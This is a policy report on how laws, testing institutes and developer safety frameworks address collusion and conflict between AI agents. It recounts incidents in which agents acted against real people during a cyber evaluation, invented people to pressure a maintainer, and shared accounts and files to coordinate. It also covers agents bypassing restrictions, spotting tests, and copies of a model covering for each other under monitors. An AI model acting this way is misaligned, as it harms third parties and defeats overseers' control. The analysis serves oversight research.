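| Proportional fault | X pays $450,000 and Y pays $270,000. The victim loses the remaining $180,000 |
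| Joint and several liability | The victim can collect the whole $900,000 from X, which then has to recover what it can from Y |
| Presumption against the organiser | X bears the main responsibility unless it proves that another company was more to blame |

The third rule gives the company best placed to choose its partners a reason to be careful, but it works only where one agent is in charge. If ten pricing agents only watch one another's prices, none of them is the organiser, so the presumption applies to no one.

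The same limit applies to Srinivasan's other main proposal, a duty to log every handoff between agents, with a verified identity for each agent. The log would record a bad instruction that X's agent gave Y's agent, but it would not cover agents that never hand anything over.

Foreseeability may be the most important defence. In 2025, a developer could say with some plausibility that it had no reason to expect its agents to combine with others in harmful ways, but that is harder to say after the incidents of 2026. AB 316 belongs on the first step because it does not mention interaction between AI systems, though it slightly raises the legal risk of ignoring the subject.

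### Whether federal law displaces them

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. As of early December 2026, no federal statute pre-empts SB 53, the RAISE Act or AB 316. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

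The Trump administration has tried to do something similar without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 required the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override some state AI laws.

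Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each stage that neither the president nor an agency can simply cancel state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). His group campaigns on the issue, but the executive order also supports his view, since it directs the government to challenge state laws in court instead of declaring them void. The Justice Department joined a fight over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled. In November 2026 the department moved its task force's work into a new body that also covers crime and foreign misuse of AI (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

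Congress could still pass a statute limiting state AI laws. The leading proposal in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would keep states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan is now rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the change, but Democrats will control both chambers from January.

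Either version would affect the framework mechanism, which is essentially a transparency rule, more than it would affect a direct rule of conduct. A state law forbidding agents to collude would not obviously concern transparency, audits or incident reports, so even the original clause might not affect it. The bill would also preserve generally applicable law, which should protect most of what AB 316 does.

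## Government testing institutes and voluntary guidance

The AI Act and the American state laws leave most testing to developers. Government institutes in Britain, the United States and the EU also test frontier models, but usually one model at a time. None of them appears to have published a planned test that scores how an agent treats other agents. Singapore and Australia have issued guidance that addresses interaction between agents, but it is voluntary and mainly for organisations that use agents, not the companies that develop the models.

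### What the institutes test and what they can demand

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within a government department. According to the publications list on its website, AISI has tested whether models can carry out cyberattacks, copy themselves, break out of isolated test environments and persuade people, and whether they would sabotage safety research. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws mainly on evaluations of general-purpose language models released up to October 2025.

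Developers give AISI access to models before release under voluntary agreements, but this access can be fragile. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. That month AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. By 12 October the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain has no major AI developer, so it depends on foreign companies and, evidently, on the US government for access.

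AISI does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out, so a developer could release a model even if AISI found that its agents colluded in every trial. The institute does not seem to want the power to prevent this. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and hopes to help industry develop best practice that could later inform formal standards.

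The British government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Depending on the wording, a duty to report near misses could apply when agents coordinate against their developer's wishes without doing much harm, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki.

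The American institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists CAISI's tasks, including helping companies develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating capabilities that could threaten national security. None of these tasks lets it forbid a release.

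CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. AI company leaders have signed voluntary commitments at the White House on internal evaluations, independent audits and board oversight. The voluntary approach may not last, since TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that a federal task force has 120 days to recommend what the government should do next.

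In July 2026 CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The institutes typically compare what individual models can do, as they did here.

The EU's AI Office is different because the AI Act lets it demand access to a model, and what it finds can lead to restrictions or a fine. Its call for tenders on agents' safety and security might produce methods for testing how agents behave toward one another, but a contractor could test much of an agent's safety without involving a second agent.

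### The joint testing exercise on agents

The institutes also work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network confirmed this name and a new focus on measurement methods in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Its third joint exercise, the largest up to then, tested agents and included participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) stress in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the aim was to learn how to test agents, and that the scores mattered less.

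Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers used two unnamed models, a large one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights. Each model received 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. It had simulated tools and chose which to use.

Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only by refusing. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. The remaining tasks were harmless in intent but easy to do unsafely, such as posting tweets from a file when one tweet contained a password.

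Averaged across languages, the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%. The best result in any language was about 57%, while some models in an earlier exercise on conversation reached about 99% in some categories. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. Results were slightly better in English than in the other languages overall, but this pattern did not hold for both models.

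An agent could fail a task without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use its tools, so these pass rates do not show how often the agents did harm. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

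AISI led a separate strand on cybersecurity. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests (see also the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They gave two open models 119 security challenges from two existing collections and varied the settings to see which affected the results. The choice of collection affected the results most. Doubling the amount of text a model could process in each attempt made almost no difference, because the models did not use the extra allowance productively.

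Neither strand placed two agents in the same task, so nobody could score how one treated the other. In the fraud and leakage tests, two other models judged the agent, but they only read the record of what it had done and could not affect it. The hidden instructions came closest to interaction, since another company's agent could send the same words. However, the instructions were fixed text in a file, so the tests did not show how an agent would respond to bargaining or to a new approach after it refused.

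A tester could adapt those tasks fairly easily by replacing the file with a second agent. The second agent might ask for the user's bank password while negotiating an ordinary purchase, and the tester would score whether the first agent revealed it. To test for collusion too, the tester could have the second agent propose a deal that cheated a third party.

Scoring such a test reliably would be harder. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that its two judge models disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases. The models were usually more lenient than the annotators, and sometimes passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. They would probably do worse with collusion, because each agent's record can look innocent until somebody reads the two together.

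Realism would be a problem too. In English alone, the agents seemed to realise at least seven times that they were in a simulation. One agent created a false identity while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly. An agent that thinks the buyers in a market are imaginary may be more willing to overcharge them, so a test could overstate how often it would collude in real trade. An agent that suspects it is in a safety test might instead behave unusually well.

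### Agents that cooperated during a British test

AISI has seen agents work together, although it had not planned to test this. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation from July 2026 in which seven models made 122 attempts on simulated computer networks. To measure the models' full ability, the institute gave them internet access and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off.

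In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

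One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, and the testers had meant each run to be a separate attempt. As on the German wiki, this kind of sharing can inflate the agents' scores.

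The incident is weak evidence of how often agents cooperate without permission. It comes from one evaluation, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe no legitimate solution existed. AISI also cannot tell when the agents understood that they were affecting real people. But the incident shows that testing agents separately may not keep them apart if they can all reach the same website.

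AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests live and review how it designs them. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The changes should make testing safer, but tighter internet controls may also stop agents in different runs from finding one another, in which case AISI will learn less about how they interact.

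The institute has since measured a related tendency directly, reporting in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A test for collusion would need much the same approach, but with a second agent in the simulation and a record of what the two do together.

### Research that could lead to group tests

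AISI addresses how AI agents behave toward one another more directly in the research it funds. By February 2026 its Alignment Project had raised £27 million with its partners and selected 60 projects. One part of AISI's research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, invites work on incentives that would steer strategic AI agents toward "desirable equilibria". In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so researchers would look for a change in the rules that made mutual cooperation stable instead.

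Another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has a programme called Scaling Trust, which is based on the idea that agents could make secure "contracts" with one another without an intermediary. Such contracts might reduce conflict, since an agent that can rely on another's promise has less reason to defect. They could also help a cartel, whose members have the same difficulty trusting one another.

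Such research may eventually improve how developers train and test agents, but no developer has to wait for it before releasing a model. Even a pre-release test by AISI or CAISI affects a release only if the developer chooses to act on the result or the government applies pressure in some other way.

CAISI and the rest of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run an initiative on AI agents that aims to foster "industry-led technical standards and protocols". NIST hopes that these will build public trust and make agents interoperable, meaning that products from different companies can work together. Interoperability will bring more agents into contact, which makes their conduct toward one another more important. But a standard for connecting agents does not specify how they should behave once connected, so two agents could comply with it and still plan a fraud together.

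Outside government, some researchers and funders have asked for tests of groups of AI agents. In its 2026 call for research proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences asks for evaluations of dangerous abilities that a group has but its members lack. Its examples include agents that coordinate to resist shutdown, and agents that divide a harmful task so that no single agent's safety filter catches it. The call also covers research on how an individual agent's tendency to cooperate or defect affects the whole system.

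By early December 2026, no government institute appeared to have announced a group test of this kind. The institutes have a reasonable excuse, because the methods are immature. Schmidt Sciences says that a shortage of realistic and reproducible testbeds is holding back progress, and that the simple games and simulated societies used so far have important limitations. A useful testbed would have to run many frontier agents for long periods with realistic tools, budgets and means of communication, and contain any dangerous behaviour that emerged.

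The immaturity of methods for testing groups of agents is less convincing as a reason not to begin. The network ran its joint exercise on single agents because the methods for testing them were immature too. A fourth exercise could do the same for groups. For instance, several institutes could run the same small market of agents and compare how they score collusion. This would be worthwhile even if it didn't produce reliable rankings of models. A sound method would also raise the state of the art that providers in the EU have to match.

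### Guidance from Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can do before they deploy it, keep named people accountable, apply technical controls and inform users. It also recommends testing agents together as well as individually, because a group may behave in ways that its members do not. An organisation can test its own agents this way, but it usually can't include agents belonging to strangers. The framework is voluntary and carries no penalties of its own.

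Australia's guidance goes into more detail. As Solomon announced in *When AI agents interact* (2026), the Australian AI Safety Institute released the framework by Reid and colleagues in August 2026. It deals only with failures that arise between agents, and it sorts deployments into three tiers according to how much authority the agents' owners share. For each tier, Reid and colleagues describe what can go wrong, which controls are available and who could apply them:

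| Tier | Who can act | Example of a failure | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation runs every agent | That organisation | A false belief spreads through a team of agents | Fixed formats for messages, a mixture of models, a way to restore an earlier state |
| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | The participants, through their shared framework | Agents settle on high prices without instructions to do so | Shared monitoring, automatic stops when prices move suspiciously |
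| Open environments: no common authority | Each organisation for its own agent, and whoever runs the public infrastructure | One agent poses as many | Identities tied to the person or company behind an agent, detection of fake clusters |

Reid and colleagues classify failures more broadly than Hammond and colleagues, whose three types are miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Reid and colleagues also include miscoordination, but they group conflict and collusion together as failures of strategy and incentives. They add the spread of errors or malicious instructions from agent to agent, and damage to the shared environment, such as an unstable marketplace or a depleted resource.

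In one experiment, an error spread even though all the agents had the same goal. Several agents shared a file system, and one of them invented a list of contacts and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should contain 93 contacts. The others took the file as proof that the list had existed and become corrupted. They all tried to recover the list, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

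The organisation in charge could have stopped this, because it controlled every agent. It could have required a fixed format for handing over work, which would have left less room for a plausible but false claim. Using different models might also have helped, since agents built on the same model tend to miss the same errors. If the organisation had saved the system's earlier state, it could have restored the system to the point before the list appeared.

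Controls are harder to arrange when the agents have different owners. Reid and colleagues give the example of two pricing agents that never exchange a message. One raises its price by a dollar, the other does the same, and each learns that its rival will match an increase instead of undercutting it. Fixed message formats would not help because there are no messages. An observer would have to see both companies' prices, and the companies would need to agree in advance to share their data and let someone stop the trading.

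Reid and colleagues also suggest "honeypot" evaluations, in which testers tell the agents that nobody is monitoring them and watch whether their behaviour changes. Agents that behave differently when they think they are unmonitored may be able to hide messages to one another. Few other tests in government-commissioned guidance directly concern a tendency relevant to collusion. But an agent could still pass by recognising the test, which the joint exercise suggests agents sometimes do.

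In open environments, an organisation has two choices. It can restrict its agent's tools, permissions and goals so tightly that a stranger's agent can do little damage. This may suit a customer service agent. Or it can deploy a more capable agent that deals only with agents that can show they follow the same voluntary standards. The second choice requires identity registers and reputation systems, which are not yet widely available.

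Attackers would also target those systems. In a Sybil attack, one agent creates many identities that vouch for one another, so even an agent that checks reputations trusts the wrong partner. A register could resist this by allowing each person only one basic credential and linking all of that person's agents to it. A company that only uses an agent cannot build such a register alone, and Reid and colleagues identify several similar risks that no existing body is in a position to manage.

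On the four-step scale, the Singaporean and Australian documents reach the third step in content, because they advise organisations to examine how agents behave together. They do not set rules for how an agent must act toward a stranger's agent. The shared agreements that Reid and colleagues describe for federated governance could go further. For example, a marketplace could forbid its members' agents from automatically matching a rival's price increase and expel any member whose agent did so. That would be a conduct requirement, but it would bind only that marketplace's members.

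### Why the guidance does not bind model developers

No statute makes the advice in either document binding. Reid and colleagues identify gaps that policymakers may want to close but make no policy recommendations, and the Australian government states that publication does not commit it to anything.

It is also practical to address the organisations that deploy agents, because they decide which tools an agent has, how much it can spend and which other systems it can reach, and they can stop it when something goes wrong. A model's developer often does not know these details. Good advice to deployers can therefore prevent many failures without changing the model.

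However, deployers can do little about a model's tendencies. If a model tends to settle on high prices whenever it meets another seller, a company that uses it can limit the prices it may set or watch it more closely, but usually can't retrain it. Thousands of companies would each have to guard against the same flaw, and some would have little reason to try because they would profit from it.

Some of the recommended controls also depend on how developers build their models. Reid and colleagues suggest monitoring the reasoning that agents write down as they work, but they accept that some oversight techniques rely on features that future models may not have. In AISI's pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are already weakening (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

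The guidance is least useful when consumers' agents deal with one another. Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, and do not directly analyse interactions between consumers' agents. For example, two people might have their agents haggle over a second-hand car. Neither person is likely to read a governance framework or monitor the conversation, so the agents' behaviour would depend mostly on the companies that built them.

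## Developers' safety frameworks and model specifications

Frontier AI developers can use their safety frameworks and model specifications to influence how agents treat one another. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks can delay a model's release, but the risks they list do not include collusion or conflict between agents. OpenAI's specification covers behaviour, but OpenAI offers models that do not yet fully follow it.

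### Which risks the frameworks cover

Different developers' frameworks have a good deal in common. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include plans to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities, and commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

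Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

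| Framework | Risks | What triggers action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI systems; automated research | A threshold of capability or use | Stronger safeguards and a published risk analysis, with delay promised only in some competitive situations |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | A "High" or "Critical" level of capability | At High, no release until safeguards have reduced the risk; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
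| OpenAI's governance framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Risk tiers, mostly based on capability | No release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |

Neither Anthropic's policy nor the risk categories and tiers in OpenAI's governance framework include a passage on agents interacting or colluding. Both documents are on the first step of the four-step scale.

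The omission is easy to defend for price-fixing. Anthropic limits its policy to the most severe harms, such as the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with other concerns elsewhere, such as in its usage policy. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from "a single incident", a phrase that also appears in SB 53 and probably excludes gradual harm from that law. Overcharging shoppers by a few dollars at a time would fall outside the scope of both companies' documents.

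Interaction between AI systems is harder to leave out of an analysis of sabotage. Anthropic's threshold for this risk covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and some ability to act independently and in secret. The policy's main example is AI systems working inside an AI company, where they could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. Code review and monitoring can be part of that argument. If copies of the same model do the reviewing, the argument also needs to consider whether they would cover for one another, though the policy leaves it to the developer to notice this.

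OpenAI's closest category is loss of control. It includes a model evading its developer's controls, as well as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This resembles "lawlessness" in the EU code but is much narrower. It would cover two agents that agreed to rob a company, but not two that agreed to fix prices.

The two companies' documents also differ in legal force. OpenAI designates its governance framework as the one that California's SB 53 requires, so the state could penalise the company for departing from it. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so California might not be able to enforce a promise about collusion that appeared only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

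### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 illustrates how a developer uses a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

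Nobody can test a model's dangerous capabilities directly on real power stations, so OpenAI uses proxy tests. Under its governance framework, a low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, so OpenAI also consults experts and runs more expensive tests. Better scaffolding may later improve the same model's performance, so the company treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule this out.

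OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. In early August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which was still in development. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. By 7 September, Nolan reported that OpenAI was rolling Astra out. The threshold had delayed Astra and changed how staff worked on it, but had not prevented its release.

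Such decisions involve a lot of judgement. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic has since revised the threshold more than once.

A company can meet the current version in two ways. Its models may be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or AI progress may run at double its normal rate, for reasons that plausibly involve automation, so that continuing the trend would probably speed up progress further. In Anthropic's example of doubling, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the methods each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold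 gain (9 × 9).

This second test measures what all of the company's AI systems achieve together, whether the work comes from one model or ten thousand copies. A developer can therefore write a threshold for a group. But Anthropic's threshold measures the group's output, and a team of agents could double the pace of research whether or not its members were hiding mistakes for one another.

### What a test of one model can miss

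A group can be more capable than any of its members. In the interview by Franklin and Rachman, the philosopher Christian List describes a 1990s study in which Nicholas Miller compared students' multiple-choice exams with those of an imaginary student who always gave the class's most common answer. The imaginary student did much better than the real students' average.

Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. If each member of a group is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often as the group grows. With members who are right 60% of the time, the figures are:

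| Members | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

If a developer set a threshold at 70% on a test of this kind, eleven copies of the model voting together would cross it even though a single copy would not. The real gain would be smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But a team can also divide up a task, which the theorem does not cover. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound, which leaves some room for such gains, but nobody knows how much room is enough without testing the team.

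Shared errors are more dangerous when one copy of a model checks another. Suppose a model slips a harmful flaw into 1 in 100 pieces of code, and a reviewing model misses 1 in 20 such flaws. If the two act independently, a flaw gets through in 1 in 2,000 pieces. If the reviewer is a copy that recognises the flaw and lets it pass, the rate is 1 in 100, which is twenty times higher. A developer that tested the writer and the reviewer separately and multiplied the results would get 1 in 2,000, and would have to test them together to discover the higher rate.

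A threshold based on capability can also miss behaviour that requires no special skill. Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, had a High rating, which measured its skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI could not have learned from that rating whether hundreds of agents would use a file-sharing service to plan an attack together. The break-in does not prove that the rating was wrong, since a more capable model also took part.

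### When a framework delays a release

Under its governance framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, unless further safeguards reduce it enough. A tendency to collude could therefore delay a release if OpenAI found that it made loss of control too likely. However, the framework's tiers for loss of control describe how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people and avoid detection. They do not include how often it joins other agents in doing so. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except those for self-improvement.

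Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't.

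The company justifies this with a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe than before. This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, with companies as the players. A critic could say that every player in a prisoner's dilemma can use it to excuse defection. Anthropic's partial answer is a set of promises that depend on what its competitors do:

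| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

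"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. But the first two commitments would not apply if it found that copies of Claude hid one another's mistakes while some competitors were taking few precautions and were about to release equally capable models. Anthropic would then have to discuss the evidence in its next risk report, which it publishes every three to six months, and explain whether the benefits justified the risk. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy would normally make that decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust would also have to approve the report if it relied heavily on the argument that competitors' models were dangerous anyway.

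The same approach could be useful for agents, because an agent that cooperates only with others that demonstrably do the same is harder to exploit than one that cooperates with everybody. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and an agent dealing with an unfamiliar agent on the internet usually has even less information.

### What a model specification adds

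Developers use safety frameworks mostly to assess what a model could do, and specifications to set out what it should do. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, lists preventing models from causing serious harm to "users or others" as one of its goals (OpenAI, 2025). The words "or others" matter when agents deal with one another, because the people who lose from a deal are often not party to it.

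OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the first is the foundation and requires a model to understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, instead of just following instructions literally.

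Suppose a shopkeeper tells a sales agent to earn as much as possible, and a rival's agent offers to keep prices high if the first agent does too. An agent that followed its instructions literally would accept, but one that considered what its owner valued would probably refuse, because most shopkeepers do not want to break competition law. Minimising harm is another reason to refuse, since the buyers would pay more. Honesty is a weaker reason, because both agents could tell their owners everything and still cheat the buyers.

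The values are therefore reasonably clear about how an agent should respond to an explicit offer, but less clear if the agents never exchange a message and each learns to match the other's price. Matching prices earns the owner more profit but harms buyers, and careful readers could disagree about whether faithfulness to the owner or harm minimisation should prevail. Values this general are too vague to reach the fourth step of the scale, though a specific instruction such as "do not match a rival's price increase automatically" would reach it.

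Some parts of the Model Spec are promises about OpenAI's own conduct. *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions one, that OpenAI will never use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. (A system message contains instructions a company gives a model before the user writes anything.) OpenAI could similarly promise never to instruct its agents to agree on prices. An auditor could check that by reading the instructions, which is much easier than judging whether a model has minimised harm. But the promise would not cover agents that collude without being told to, as pricing agents may.

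A specification also has less influence over releases than a framework. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, and said it was exploring training methods to help them learn its principles. It evidently did not consider the gap a reason to withdraw the models. This is understandable, since a developer that waited for a model to follow every line of a long document might never release one. But a rule about other agents could therefore remain in a specification for years while the models broke it. The EU code requires a provider to send the specification to the AI Office, but does not forbid the release of a model that departs from it.

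Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, a written set of principles that guides the model's behaviour. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to the constitution in its plan for the automated-research threshold. Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, including training processes or data that conflict with the constitution. It also plans to systematically assess Claude's propensities. Applying these checks to how copies of Claude treat one another would show whether the model kept to its principles in a group. A bad result would not automatically delay a release, but Anthropic would have to take it into account when arguing that the model was safe.

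### Changes after the summer of 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack has made the distinction between safety frameworks and model specifications less clear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Doubts about how a model behaves had therefore delayed training, even though the Preparedness Framework is organised around what a model can do. OpenAI promised to revise that framework but does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

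OpenAI also separated its risky experiments more strictly from the internet and from one another, and extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, the reasoning available to them and the full sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the staff on duty, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The system is compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation.

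Such monitoring would have had a good chance of catching the agents that posted on the German wiki, because they were bypassing a restriction. It would be less likely to catch agents that made plans over a channel they were allowed to use. OpenAI lists unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards among the things its investigators look for, but not collusion. It also does not say whether they compare the records of several agents, which they would need to do to detect a plan in which each agent's part looked harmless.

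Two other developments make the job harder. Nolan reports that OpenAI found in its evaluations that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Its safety would then depend on the defending models not colluding with the models they guard against.

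By November OpenAI had different safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. It also reports that the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

### OpenAI's standard for disclosing misalignment

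In early September, after the press revealed the wiki incident, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define when and how it would share such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September, it released the promised standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on unexpected behaviour.

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a possible case of unexpected model behaviour, which safety and alignment staff investigate before deciding whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but it sets no timetable for complex ones. The Hugging Face attack would have gone on the third track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans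 regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the kind of incident that outsiders most need to hear about has no deadline. A company may have to warn a victim and repair the damage before it publishes details, but it could still set a deadline for a short first notice.

Two of the first six reports are about agents sharing information with one another. In one, models used a software repository as a message board, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The other happened in April 2026, before the activity on the German wiki began. OpenAI had asked a group of agents to complete a workbook together using only local files. They had trouble passing files to one another, so one agent uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

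The agents in the workbook case had compatible goals, and OpenAI wanted them to cooperate, but the way they did so exposed the files to strangers. A rule that only told agents to help one another would have made this more likely, while a rule against all unapproved sharing might have left the workbook unfinished. It would have been better for the agents to tell a person that the file-sharing did not work.

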